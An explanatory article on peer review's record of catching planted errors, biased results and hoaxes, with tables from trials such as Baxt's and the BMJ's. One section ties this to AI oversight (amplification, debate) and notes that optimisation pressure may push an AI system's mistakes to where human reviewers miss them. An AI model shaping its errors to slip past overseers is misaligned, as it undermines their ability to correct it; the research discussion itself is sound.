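# Planted errors, hoaxes and nonsense papers that passed expert review

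## How expert review works and what counts as a miss

In peer review, an academic journal asks outside experts, called reviewers or referees, to read a submitted paper before the editor decides whether to publish it. Most scholarly fields rely on this practice, and readers tend to treat a paper that has passed it as sound. Researchers and hoaxers have tested that assumption. Some put deliberate errors into manuscripts and counted how many the reviewers reported. Others sent journals papers they knew to be worthless, or text that a computer program had written. A few scientists have also published invented data in leading journals, sometimes for years, before anyone stopped them. These episodes are evidence of how reliably careful experts catch flaws when they have little time.

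Peer review began as a way of choosing papers. Drozdz and Ladomery (2024), in *The Peer Review Process*, trace it to 1731, when the editor of *Medical Essays and Observations* sent articles to knowledgeable readers to select what to print, not to validate it. They date the use of outside reviewers to judge the quality of manuscripts to 1893, at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ). The term still covers a wide range of practices. Drawing on 13 years as editor of the BMJ, Smith (2006) argued in *Peer review* that nobody can define the process well enough for fifty observers to agree on whether they were watching it. His examples ranged from a reviewer who thinks the paper looks all right to one who asks for the data and repeats the analysis.

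### From submission to decision

*Opening the black box* (Walshe and Ashby, 2025) describes for prospective authors the fairly ordinary process that manuscripts go through at the journal *Palliative Medicine*. Staff first check that the files are complete and readable, without judging the science. Five screening editors, who mostly do this work in the evenings and at weekends, then decide whether the paper deserves outside review. They decline about two-thirds of manuscripts at this point, often because the question is not new enough or the methods do not support the conclusions. Editors call this step triage and a refusal here a desk rejection.

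The share of papers rejected at the desk, without external review, differs between journals. The BMJ under Smith rejected 60% this way. *Global Health Action at 15* reports that another medical journal desk-rejects about half of its submissions and rejects half of the rest after review, so roughly one in four gets through. According to *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, a single editor typically makes the desk decision from the title, the abstract and a brief inspection, and editors of the same journal who independently screened the same submissions agreed only modestly. A desk rejection is therefore weak evidence that anybody found an error. Desk rejection also means that a doctored manuscript may never reach the reviewers it was meant to test.

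If the paper passes triage, an editor looks for reviewers, usually at least two. *Palliative Medicine* increasingly has to invite more than 20 people to secure two. An editor who receives conflicting reports may send the paper to a third reviewer. *Reviewing manuscripts for scientific journals* gives two to four weeks as the common allowance for a review, though the reading takes hours. Hardly any journal pays reviewers. Drozdz and Ladomery explain that reviewers volunteer to keep up with their field, to add a line to their CV, and because they expect others to do the same for them.

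Each reviewer then writes a report, generally a list of major and minor points, and usually recommends a decision. Finding errors is only part of the job, and reviewers for *Palliative Medicine* also assess originality, clarity and the paper's contribution to clinical or policy debate. Their recommendations are, in Walshe and Ashby's words, "advisory, not binding". The editor may consult colleagues or a statistician before choosing among rejection, major revision, minor revision and acceptance. Papers are rarely accepted without some revision. After a major revision, the paper commonly goes back to its original reviewers, who may notice something they missed the first time. A study that counts only first-round reports does not include the errors reviewers catch in later rounds.

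### What reviewers see

Reviewers receive the manuscript with its tables, figures and any supplementary files. They usually do not receive the raw data, analysis code or laboratory records. In Smith's experience, reviewers who ask for raw data and repeat the analyses are "vanishingly rare". The BMJ required authors who submitted papers to provide the data if editors demanded it. Its editors did so once or twice, and found checking the data difficult, expensive and slow.

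Reviewers could often get the underlying data if they asked. In *Journal policies and editors' opinions on peer review*, a 2020 survey, 200 of 210 editors said they would support a reviewer's request for raw data, although about one in six of these would want a compelling reason. Authors are fairly willing to share data too. Over nine months, the editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* requested patient-level data and statistical code for the randomised trials they sent out for review. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) examined the 68 manuscripts for which this process worked. Fifty-three had no statement on the availability of data and 66 had none on code, yet authors supplied data for 59 trials when the journal asked. Six groups of authors reported errors in their own manuscripts after receiving the request, with no other prompting.

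Most reviewers don't ask for data or code, out of habit and lack of time. In interviews for *Open science practices among early-career human-computer interaction researchers in the US*, researchers said they did not request either when the conference did not require it. Even when authors submit code, reviewers may not run it. One engineer surveyed for *Reproducibility and replicability in research*, a study of 452 professors by Chakravorti, Koneru and Rajtmajer (2025), said he was unwilling to do so because of time pressure.

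Whether a reviewer needs the raw data depends on the flaw. A wrong statistical test may be visible in the text, but invented measurements may leave no trace in the reported averages. Medical Brief reports that John Carlisle, an anaesthetist who screened trials submitted to *Anaesthesia*, judged 1% of trials to be "zombies", his word for trials with fatal flaws, when he had only summary tables. When he had individual patients' records, the share was higher than the one in ten he had expected. The trials with patient records were not a random sample, so the comparison probably mixes the effect of seeing the data with real differences between the trials. Still, missing a flaw that only the raw data would expose is weak evidence about a reviewer's skill as a reader.

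### Three questions about one flaw

Accounts of peer review often fail to distinguish between whether a reviewer noticed a flaw, whether the reviewer recommended rejection, and whether the journal published the paper. Suppose a manuscript claims to have randomly assigned patients to a new drug, but its methods paragraph shows that doctors chose who received it. One reviewer notices the contradiction, takes it for a wording mistake and recommends major revision. Another misses it and recommends rejection because the topic is stale. The editor, short of space, declines the paper. The only reviewer who found the flaw did not recommend rejection, and the journal's decision, though defensible, had nothing to do with the flaw. The number of rejections can therefore be higher or lower than the number of detections.

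A *miss* is a real flaw that the reviewer does not report, even if the reviewer noticed it, because readers of the report cannot tell the difference. A *false alarm* is a report of a flaw that does not exist, or the rejection of sound work because of such a flaw. The *detection rate* is the share of known errors that a reviewer or group of reviewers reports. The *base rate* is the share of submitted papers that are flawed or fake. The table gives invented numbers for one reviewer who reads 200 papers, 20 of which contain one flaw each.

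| | Reviewer reports a flaw | Reviewer reports no flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers | 8 | 12 (misses) | 20 |
| Sound papers | 18 (false alarms) | 162 | 180 |
| Total | 26 | 174 | 200 |

Of the 200 papers, 20 are flawed, a base rate of 10%. The reviewer catches 8 of those 20, a detection rate of 40%, and wrongly flags 18 of the 180 sound papers, a false-alarm rate of 10%. These figures have to be read together, because a reviewer who flagged every paper would have a detection rate of 100%.

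Notice what happens to the papers that pass. Of the 174 without a reported flaw, 162 are sound, which is 93%. Somebody who looked only at these might think the reviewer excellent, although the reviewer missed more than half of the flaws. The good result comes mostly from the authors, who submitted few flawed papers to begin with. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate of false alarms on sound papers, the flawed share of the papers that pass is

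*b*(1 − *d*) / [*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)].

With the numbers in the table, this comes to about 7%. If the base rate were 50% and the reviewer performed exactly as before, it would be 40%. So neither the detection rate nor the quality of the published literature is enough on its own to infer the other.

### Four kinds of episode

A *planted error* is a flaw that researchers deliberately put into a manuscript to count how many reviewers notice it. Because they know how many errors they planted, they can calculate a detection rate directly from the reviewers' reports. They can't learn how common errors are in ordinary manuscripts, because they chose how many to plant. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than accidental ones.

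A *hoax paper* is one that its authors know to be worthless and submit to see whether a journal will accept it. The result is usually an acceptance or a rejection, and what the reviewers noticed may never become public. A *selection effect* also distorts the record of hoaxes, because hoaxers have little reason to announce a rejection and so only some attempts become known.

A *generated paper* is a paper whose text was produced by a program. The text can be meaningless or coherent. SCIgen, for example, assembles meaningless mock computer-science papers from stock phrases, while a language model can write coherent ones. The term applies regardless of motive. A generated paper may be a hoax, or an author may submit it in earnest to lengthen a publication list.

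*Fabricated data* raise a different difficulty, because the rest of the paper may be competent. Drozdz and Ladomery include keeping out papers made from fake data among the aims of peer review. Patel (2014), in *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review*, objects that the system rests on honesty and trust and so "is not designed to detect fraud". Patel describes more accurately what reviewers can do, because journals may well aim to keep out fake data but seldom give reviewers the records they would need to detect it. The public learns about fabrication mainly from inquiries after publication, and no count includes undiscovered fraud.

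### Why these episodes interest people who study AI oversight

An *overseer* is a person whose judgment of an AI system's answers is used to train or approve the system. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes breaking up tasks that are too large for one person to judge. In an *amplification tree*, a person answers a hard question by passing sub-questions to copies or models of that person, who may do the same. One of the paper's examples is the choice between two designs for a public transit system. In a three-node tree, the person at the top asks one copy which design is more useful and another which costs less, then weighs the two answers and decides. The copy working on cost could ask further copies about construction and maintenance. In training, a model learns to imitate the answers of the whole group, then replaces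 the copies in the next round. *HCH*, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealised amplification tree in which every node is the same human with access to further such trees.

The scheme depends on how often the person at each node errs. If each of three nodes goes wrong 10% of the time, independently, and any one mistake spoils the result, the final answer is wrong 27% of the time. With seven nodes, the figure is 52%. The person at the top can lower this rate by recognising bad sub-answers, much as a referee does with a manuscript, but Christiano and colleagues do not report how often people detect them. They tested their method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-coded algorithm in place of the human, and they acknowledge that these tests do not show whether people can split up real tasks. In a UK AI Security Institute post, *Dodging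 systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Hilton and Irving discuss debate, a related scheme in which AI systems argue before a human judge. They treat the human judgments as the leaves of a tree and look for arguments that still hold when the judgments are wrong on some fraction ε of the questions. One commenter asked how an experiment could verify ε when many of the questions have no known right answer.

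Planted errors avoid that objection for one kind of expert judgment, because the experimenters know where the flaws are. But referees and overseers work under different conditions, and the flaws may differ too. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that optimisation pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. If that is right, detection rates for ordinary errors would overstate how many of an AI system's mistakes overseers catch. Frauds and the more careful hoaxes would be closer precedents, because their authors wrote them to get past reviewers.

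## Trials that planted errors in manuscripts

Two medical journals, *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and the BMJ, ran the main trials of this kind, using their own reviewers as subjects. The trials differed in design but had similar results, with reviewers each finding, on average, between a quarter and a third of the planted major errors.

### An invented trial of a migraine drug

William Baxt and three colleagues wrote a manuscript about a fictitious clinical trial. Patients with acute migraine received either intravenous propranolol or a placebo, without patients or doctors knowing which, and the drug supposedly reduced the pain. The group planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in the manuscript and sent it to 262 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, 203 of whom returned a review. Their study, *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, appeared in 1998. *Our system of Peer Review is flawed; how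 might AI help?* (Sullivan, 2024) reproduces its abstract.

All but four of the 203 reviewers recommended a decision. Those who recommended rejection had reported the most errors.

| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors reported | Minor errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17.3% | 11.8% |
| Revise | 67 | 29.6% | 22.0% |
| Reject | 117 | 39.1% | 25.2% |

A plain average of the three rates for major errors would be 29%, but it would give the 15 reviewers who wanted to accept the paper as much weight as the 117 who wanted to reject it. Weighting each rate by the size of its group gives

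(15 × 17.3% + 67 × 29.6% + 117 × 39.1%) / 199 ≈ 34%.

The average reviewer therefore reported 3.4 of the 10 major errors and 3 of the 13 minor errors (23%).

Baxt's group also found that 68% of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the paper's conclusions. This is arguably worse than the overall rate, because checking conclusions against results is one of a referee's most basic tasks. About 65 reviewers noticed the problem. Even if all of them recommended rejection, some 50 others did so for other reasons.

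### Blinded reviewers and signed reports

Godlee and colleagues published a trial in *JAMA* the same year. They added eight weaknesses to a paper the BMJ had accepted and sent it to 420 BMJ reviewers. The 221 reviewers (53%) who returned reports commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether reviewers do better work when they cannot see who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. They randomly divided the reviewers into five groups. Groups 1 and 2 received the manuscript without the authors' names and affiliations, and groups 3 and 4 received it with them. Groups 1 and 3 had to sign their reports, while groups 2 and 4 returned theirs unsigned. Group 5 received the manuscript in the BMJ's usual way, with the authors' names and a request for anonymous comments, and did not know they were in a study.

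Godlee found no statistically significant difference between the groups in the number of weaknesses that reviewers reported. The means were 1.7, 2.1 and 1.8 for the first three groups and 1.9 for groups 4 and 5 combined. The fifth group is also relevant to the other trials, because people may read differently when they know they are being tested. There was no sign here that knowing about the test made reviewers much more or much less careful.

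Reviewers who could not see the authors' names found as few weaknesses as those who could, but their odds of recommending rejection were half as high. The 95% confidence interval for this odds ratio ran from 0.3 to 1.0, so the effect may be small. In a hypothetical case where 60% of the reviewers who saw the names recommended rejection, half the odds would mean that 43% of the others did. Other researchers have deliberately changed the authors' names or the result to measure such effects.

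### Three papers for the same reviewers

The largest of the trials also took place at the BMJ. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) tested whether training helps reviewers, which required several test papers for each person. The researchers took three published reports of randomised trials, all about ways of organising clinical work, removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each.

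Of the 1,256 reviewers assessed, 609 agreed to take part. All of them received the first paper before any training. One group then attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package by post, and a control group got neither. The second paper followed two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later. Two researchers who did not know which group each reviewer was in counted the errors noted in every report. Their counts agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement), so it was usually clear whether a reviewer had reported an error.

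Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that reviewers across all groups found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers respectively. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on failures of peer review, between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper. The table compares these results with those of the two earlier trials.

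| Trial | Major errors planted | Reviews | Mean number reported | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt (1998) | 10 | 199 | 3.4 | 34% |
| Godlee (1998) | 8 | 221 | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 | 418–522 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 | 418–522 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 | 418–522 | 3.0 | 33% |

The last three rows don't show that reviewers improve with practice, because most of the rise between the first paper and the second came from weaker reviewers dropping out. Those who left after the first paper had reported 2.11 major errors on average, against 2.67 for those who carried on. Two of the three groups had also had training by the second paper, and the papers may have differed in difficulty.

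Schroter and colleagues asked for each review within three weeks, and the reviewers recorded how long each one took. Training made no significant difference to the time they spent. All three groups spent less time on the third paper than on the first two, but the average number of errors they reported did not fall.

It is unclear how far these rates apply to ordinary reviewing. Schroter and colleagues told reviewers that the papers were part of a study, did not pay them, and sent them manuscripts much worse than those the BMJ normally sends out for review. Some reviewers searched the literature and found the original articles. A few of these assumed that the papers must be good, while others realised that somebody had tampered with them and looked harder. Fewer than half of the eligible reviewers had volunteered, and volunteers are probably keener than average. Some of these factors would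 raise the rates and others would lower them, and nobody has measured their net effect.

All three trials also used medical manuscripts, and the researchers collected their data in the 1990s and early 2000s. Medical journals now rely more on trial registers and reporting checklists. Detection rates could be quite different in a field such as mathematics, where a referee can in principle check a whole proof by reading the manuscript.

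### Errors that reviewers found and errors they missed

Reviewers found an average of three of the nine errors. They found some errors more often than others, but did not consistently find the same three. In all three BMJ papers, they reported biased randomisation more often than any other error. More than 60% of reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, while for every paper fewer than 40% of the other reviewers did. Reviewers were less likely to find errors that concern the context of a study, and Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to rely on reviewers to find these.

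It makes sense that biased randomisation comes first. A randomised trial uses chance to decide who gets the treatment, so that the groups are alike in other respects. If a doctor can steer healthier patients into one group, any difference in outcome may come from the steering. Medical researchers learn to ask about this early in their training, and the answer is usually in one or two sentences of the methods section, so reviewers know what to look for and where.

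Errors of context are different because the manuscript may not contain what the reviewer needs to recognise them. If a paper falsely claims to be the first to study a question, a reviewer who does not know the earlier studies would have to search the literature to find the error. The BMJ trial may have made this problem worse than usual, because its reviewers came from all over medicine and the papers were often outside their specialities. Schroter's group tried to reduce the problem by choosing papers about trials of medical records and communication, which matter in every branch of health care, but specialists might still have caught more of the errors of context.

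Still, reviewers also miss flaws that they could find from the text alone. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) gave 260 readers a report that already contained discrepancies, meaning statements or results that cannot both be true. The readers found these difficult to detect. One discrepancy was a figure of 18.1% for a group of 200 patients. Each patient makes up 0.5% of the group, so no whole number of patients can come to 18.1%. Anyone can check this with simple arithmetic, but few people think of dividing while they read. Knowing what to check seems to help a reviewer more than having the evidence in view.

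### Reviewers who stop after a fatal flaw

Critics of these trials object that reviewers do not list every error they notice. A reviewer who has found a flaw serious enough to reject the paper has little reason to spend another hour writing down the rest. The researchers count the unlisted errors as misses, so the measured detection rate is too low. Schroter and colleagues themselves acknowledge that some reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to reject a paper.

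In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer in a BMJ experiment recalled telling the journal that the manuscript had several fatal flaws, listing three and offering a fuller list on request. The BMJ never asked for it, so any other flaws the reviewer had noticed were not counted. The reviewer had not known that the paper was part of an experiment, which is consistent with Godlee's fifth group and rules out the later trial, where everybody knew.

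The objection applies only to reviewers who thought they had found a fatal flaw and so had no need to list the other errors. Reviewers who recommend acceptance don't think they have found one, yet the 15 who wanted to accept Baxt's manuscript reported 17% of its major errors. The 67 who wanted revisions reported 30%, although they had a reason to be thorough, since authors are supposed to fix whatever reviewers list. In the BMJ trial too, reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported fewer errors than those who did. If stopping early were the main cause of short lists, the reviewers who recommended rejection should have written the shortest ones.

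This comparison has its own weakness. People often recommend acceptance or revision because they have noticed few errors, so the group contains more than its share of inattentive readers. Their low rates show that many misses were real, but not how many errors the other reviewers noticed and didn't list. If all 117 reviewers who rejected Baxt's manuscript had noticed all ten major errors and left most of them out of their reports, the overall rate would be 70%, because the other 82 reviewers reported 27% on average. That is an upper limit, and nobody believes that all 117 noticed everything. If they noticed 50% more errors than they listed, the overall rate would rise from 34% to 46%, and reviewers would still have missed more than half of the major errors.

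In the training trial, 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejecting the second paper, compared with 76% of the control group. The self-taught group also listed more major errors, 3.14 against 2.13. If reviewers who reject a paper usually stop writing early, the self-taught group should have listed fewer errors, unless the training also taught them to write fuller reports, which it may have done. On balance, the objection is sound, but the effect is too small to explain the low rates. The published figures somewhat understate what reviewers notice, and the gap is probably widest for the best reviewers.

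The letter writer also complained, more broadly, that the BMJ's staff treated reviewing as a technical task of spotting errors rather than a matter of scholarly judgement. On that view, a reviewer's recommendation is a fairer test than the list of errors they found, but the recommendations were not very reassuring either. Of the 199 reviewers who gave Baxt's group a recommendation, 82 (41%) did not recommend rejecting a paper with ten major errors. On the first BMJ paper, 30% of the reviewers who stayed in the study and 42% of those who left after it did not recommend rejection. Schroter's group considered rejection the most appropriate recommendation for all three papers.

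### Papers with a single flaw

Each of these test papers contained between eight and ten serious errors. A reviewer who misses most of them still has a fairly good chance of stopping the paper, because one or two can be enough to reject it. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of finding each of nine errors, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.71⁹, or about 95%, compared with 29% if the paper contains only one of those errors.

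If all reviewers had the same ability and found errors independently, the standard deviation of their scores on the first BMJ paper would be about 1.4 errors, but *Keep calm and carry on* reports 1.9. Some reviewers therefore found many more errors than others, and the share who found none was probably higher than the 5% that the simple calculation implies.

None of the three trials included an otherwise competent paper with one serious mistake, which is a harder test and probably closer to what a reviewer faces at a good journal. A reviewer's chance of catching the mistake would depend heavily on its type, so the average over nine assorted errors is only a rough guide. The detection rates from these trials may be too high for a single flaw, because a manuscript full of blunders puts readers on guard, while a tidy one may let them relax. But a single mistake may also stand out more when there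 are no others to distract from it.

### Training

Of the BMJ reviewers who attended training workshops and answered the question, 81% thought the quality of their reviews would improve, as did 82% of the group given self-taught training. On the next paper, both groups reported more major errors than the control group.

| | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| Self-taught | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
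| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

The self-taught group found about one more error than the untrained reviewers on the second paper and about two-thirds of an error more on the third. After adjusting for reviewers' scores on the first paper and for the number of comparisons, Schroter and colleagues no longer found a significant difference on the third, and they concluded that the benefit had disappeared within six months. In their table, however, the trained reviewers did not get worse. The gap narrowed because the control group improved more than the trained group, perhaps through practice or because its weaker members had left. Editors rated the self-taught group's reviews only slightly higher on a five-point scale (2.85 against 2.56), a difference smaller than the 0.4 points that the researchers had decided in advance would matter to an editor.

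Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* summarises a 2023 review of ten randomised trials of reviewer training and similar measures. Cochrane, an organisation that compiles evidence on health care, reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of 9 errors and untrained ones 2.7. This is not independent confirmation of the BMJ trial, because the comparison comes from that same trial, with 418 reviewers, and the averages match those for its third paper. Cochrane put the difference at 0.55 errors (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90) and rated the certainty of the evidence as low. The other nine trials measured different things, such as how editors rated the reviewers' reports or whether an emailed reminder to use a checklist led to fuller reporting in the manuscripts. The reminders had little or no effect.

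Training affected reviewers' recommendations for longer than it affected how many errors they found. On the third paper, the difference in errors found was no longer significant, but 91% of the self-taught group wanted to reject, compared with 74% of the control group. The trained reviewers may have understood better how serious the errors were, or they may simply have become harsher. The researchers could not tell which, because every test paper deserved rejection. To measure false alarms, they would have had to send out some sound papers too, or count reviewers' complaints about passages where nothing was wrong. Baxt, Godlee and Schroter did not report such a count.

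### A checklist for novices

Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) did count false alarms in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, but they studied a narrower task. Reviewers checked whether real manuscripts, with whatever omissions their authors had left in them, reported what they should. The standard was CONSORT, a guideline that lists what the report of a randomised trial must contain, such as how the researchers assigned patients to groups and what harms occurred.

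Chauvin's group recruited 119 students, junior doctors and other early-career researchers who had never reviewed a randomised trial. Each completed an online training module and then assessed one manuscript with a tool called COBPeer, which breaks each requirement into yes-or-no questions. Eight of the nine items came from CONSORT. For the ninth, the novice had to look up the trial in a public register and check whether its authors had switched the primary outcome, the main measure of success they had named in advance. The researchers asked the novices to take no more than 30 minutes, though nobody timed them. For comparison, they used the journals' own reviewers' reports on the same manuscripts, and counted an item as flagged if any reviewer had raised it. Pairs of experts in systematic reviews supplied the correct answers.

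The novices classified 6.39 of the nine items correctly on average, and the usual reviewers 5.03. Reviewers scored points both for flagging inadequately reported items and for saying nothing about adequately reported ones, so these scores are not counts of flaws found. Most items were adequately reported. A table in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* divides the 1,071 items into groups of 421 and 650, and the accuracy figures fit only if the 650 are the adequately reported ones. A reviewer who never flagged anything would therefore have scored about 5.5 out of 9, which is higher than the usual reviewers' average.

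The separate rates are more informative.

| | Novices with COBPeer | Usual reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete CONSORT items flagged | 86% | 20% |
| Complete CONSORT items wrongly flagged | 39% | 23% |
| Switched primary outcomes flagged | 61% | 11% |
| Unswitched outcomes wrongly flagged | 23% | 2% |

For the CONSORT items, the usual reviewers commented on complete reporting about as often as on incomplete reporting, so their comments gave an editor almost no information about which items were incomplete. That does not make them bad reviewers, because nobody had given them this checklist and many were presumably thinking about whether the study was worth doing. The experts also counted an omission only if it would seriously hinder someone compiling a systematic review, so some of the supposed false alarms were probably reasonable requests for more detail.

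The novices caught far more of the omissions, but they also wrongly flagged nearly two in five of the complete items, so an editor would have to check their complaints before sending them to the authors. That check is quick enough when the question is whether a paper describes its randomisation. The same approach is much less certain to work for errors of reasoning, such as a conclusion that the results do not support, because that judgement is hard to break into yes-or-no questions that a beginner can answer. Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, found no improvement in the final manuscripts in two earlier trials of checklists. Adding a statistical reviewer did improve them, in two trials at a single Spanish medical journal.

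The novices had never reviewed a randomised trial before, so their success in finding omissions probably came from their instructions rather than experience. They had a single task and a list of exactly what to look for, including an instruction to open the trial register, a step that a busy referee can easily forget.

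## Trials that changed the authors' names or the result

A reviewer's opinion of a paper's conclusion or its authors may affect how many errors the reviewer reports. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning reviewers one of two versions of a manuscript that differ in only one respect, such as the main result or the authors' names. Both versions contain the same flaws, so if the detection rates differ by more than chance would explain, that change caused the difference.

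### A positive and a negative result

EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial in which Emerson and colleagues had 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals assess a report of a fictitious experiment. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, every patient in the experiment received an antibiotic before a joint replacement or spine operation, and half received antibiotics for another 24 hours afterwards. The positive version of the report said one treatment worked better, while the other version reported no difference. Both contained the same five subtle errors in the same places. The reviewers knew that they might receive a test manuscript that year and could opt out, but nobody told them which manuscript it was.

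The table gives the results. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* quotes the error counts and methods scores from the published abstract.

| | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Planted errors reported, out of five | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Average score for the methods section | 8.24 | 7.53 |

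Reviewers reported 8% of the errors in the positive version and 17% in the other. Both rates are well below those for major errors in the earlier trials, presumably because Emerson's group made the errors hard to see. The methods sections were identical, but reviewers scored the one in the positive version higher.

Reviewers who had decided against the no-difference version may have reported some of the extra errors to justify rejecting it, but some who wanted to publish it probably reported more errors too. Only 20% of those who read that version recommended against publishing it. If the other 80% had reported errors at the same rate as readers of the positive version, the 20% would have needed to report an average of 2.6 of the five errors to bring the overall average up to 0.85, which is a lot for errors this subtle.

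The gap in recommendations came mostly from one journal. At *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, 98% of reviewers recommended publishing the positive version and 71% recommended publishing the other version. At *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Seth Leopold, the surgeon who presented the results, had chosen a question that surgeons were still debating, so that either answer would matter to patients. Reviewers had little reason to find the negative result implausible, but they had some reason to question its methods, because a trial with too few patients can miss a real difference. That might justify part of the gap in the methods scores, but it is less clear why it would lead reviewers to report twice as many of the planted errors.

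### Results against the reviewer's own school

For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney chose 75 reviewers whose views he thought he could predict. They were guest reviewers for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted behaviourist methods such as rewarding children for good work. Some psychologists argued at the time that rewards undermine a child's own interest in a task, but behaviourists firmly denied this.

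Mahoney's manuscript described a fictitious experiment in which one group of preschool children won toy prizes for solving puzzles. It compared how much these children played with the puzzles once the prizes stopped with how much children who had never received prizes did. Some reviewers received results that favoured rewards. For a second group, Mahoney swapped the labels and data of two curves, so that the results for the rewarded children changed places with those for children who had simply had access to the puzzles. A third group saw only the introduction and methods. The last two groups received ambiguous results, which were interpreted in the discussion section as supporting the behaviourist view for one group and opposing it for the other.

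A typing error in the manuscript let Mahoney measure error detection, which he had not planned to do. According to the methods section, the experimenters had divided eight children equally into three groups, which is impossible, and the results table showed 12 children. Mahoney counted how many of the 67 reviewers who replied had pointed this out. His percentages imply the group sizes in the table. Ratings run from 0 to 6.

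| Version | Reviewers | Methods rating | Recommendation | Noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour rewards | 12 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Results against rewards | 14 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 14 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Ambiguous results, discussion favours rewards | 13 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Ambiguous results, discussion against rewards | 14 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

The papers in the first two rows had the same introduction and procedure. One reviewer called the version with welcome results "a very fine study", while another found so many problems in the version with unwelcome results that it was "difficult to decide where to begin". The reviewers were not careless. Some wrote several pages, and one worked out an analysis of variance by hand on the invented data.

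The evidence on error detection is weaker than the percentages make it look. Three of 12 reviewers noticed the error in the welcome version, and ten of 14 noticed it in the unwelcome one. The difference is only just statistically significant at the usual threshold, and it would not have been if one more of the 12 had noticed the error.

The last two rows also fit badly with the idea that reviewers check conclusions they dislike more closely. Reviewers who read a discussion favourable to rewards noticed the error more often than those who read a hostile one. The two groups had only 27 reviewers between them, so this difference may be due to chance, as may some of the gap between the first two rows. Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' opinions from the journal they worked for, and some may not have held the views he assumed.

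### Famous authors

Okike and colleagues kept the result the same and changed whether reviewers could see the authors' names. Their fake manuscript, about communication and safety during surgery, contained five subtle errors, according to Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016). They sent it to reviewers for *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, one of the two journals in Emerson's trial. Sixty-two reviewers saw the names of the supposed authors, and 57 did not. The supposed authors were two prestigious surgeons from prominent institutions, according to Flemming's *Does author prestige influence peer review?* (2016).

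Of the reviewers who saw the authors' names, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not. Those who saw the names also gave scores about one point higher on a ten-point scale in every category, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of the eight. Both groups reported fewer than one of the five errors on average, with no significant difference between them.

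Okike's group had expected famous names to make reviewers less likely to detect the errors. This hypothesis appears in the trial's registry entry, MedPath's *Testing for the Presence of Authorship Bias in Peer Review*. The researchers did not register the trial in advance because they feared that reviewers would find out about it. However, they are unlikely to have changed the hypothesis to fit the data, since the data contradict it.

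Okike's trial could have missed a small effect. If the number of errors each reviewer found varied about as much as it would by chance alone, the trial had a better than 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as Emerson's, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a gap half that size. Famous names may therefore lead reviewers to catch slightly fewer errors.

In Godlee's trial at the BMJ, seeing the authors' names made no difference to error detection either, but reviewers who saw them were more likely to recommend rejection. Okike's trial may have found the opposite effect on recommendations because it used prestigious names, but it had no version with unknown authors, so it can't separate the effect of prestige from the effect of seeing any names.

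Another problem with trials that hide the names on real manuscripts is that reviewers can often guess who wrote them. In *The effects of blinding on acceptance of research papers by peer review* (1994), Fisher and colleagues found that 50 of 108 reviewers correctly identified the authors, mostly from references to earlier work or because they knew the research. Okike's fabricated study largely avoided this problem. Fisher's group also found no sign that visible names helped authors with long publication records. Such authors got better scores only from reviewers who could not see the names.

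In a 1990 trial, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, McNutt and colleagues reported that hiding authors' names improved reviews. Reviews of the manuscripts without names scored 3.5 for quality on a five-point scale, against 3.1 for the others. The gain was modest, and a better review does not necessarily report more errors.

### Published articles under invented names

For *Peer-review practices of psychological journals* (1982), Peters and Ceci chose 12 published articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments, one from each of 12 well-regarded journals. They replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential, and sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier.

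Three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised an article, which ended the test for three of the 12 articles. The other nine went through review again. Sixteen of their 18 referees recommended against publication, and the journals rejected eight of the nine.

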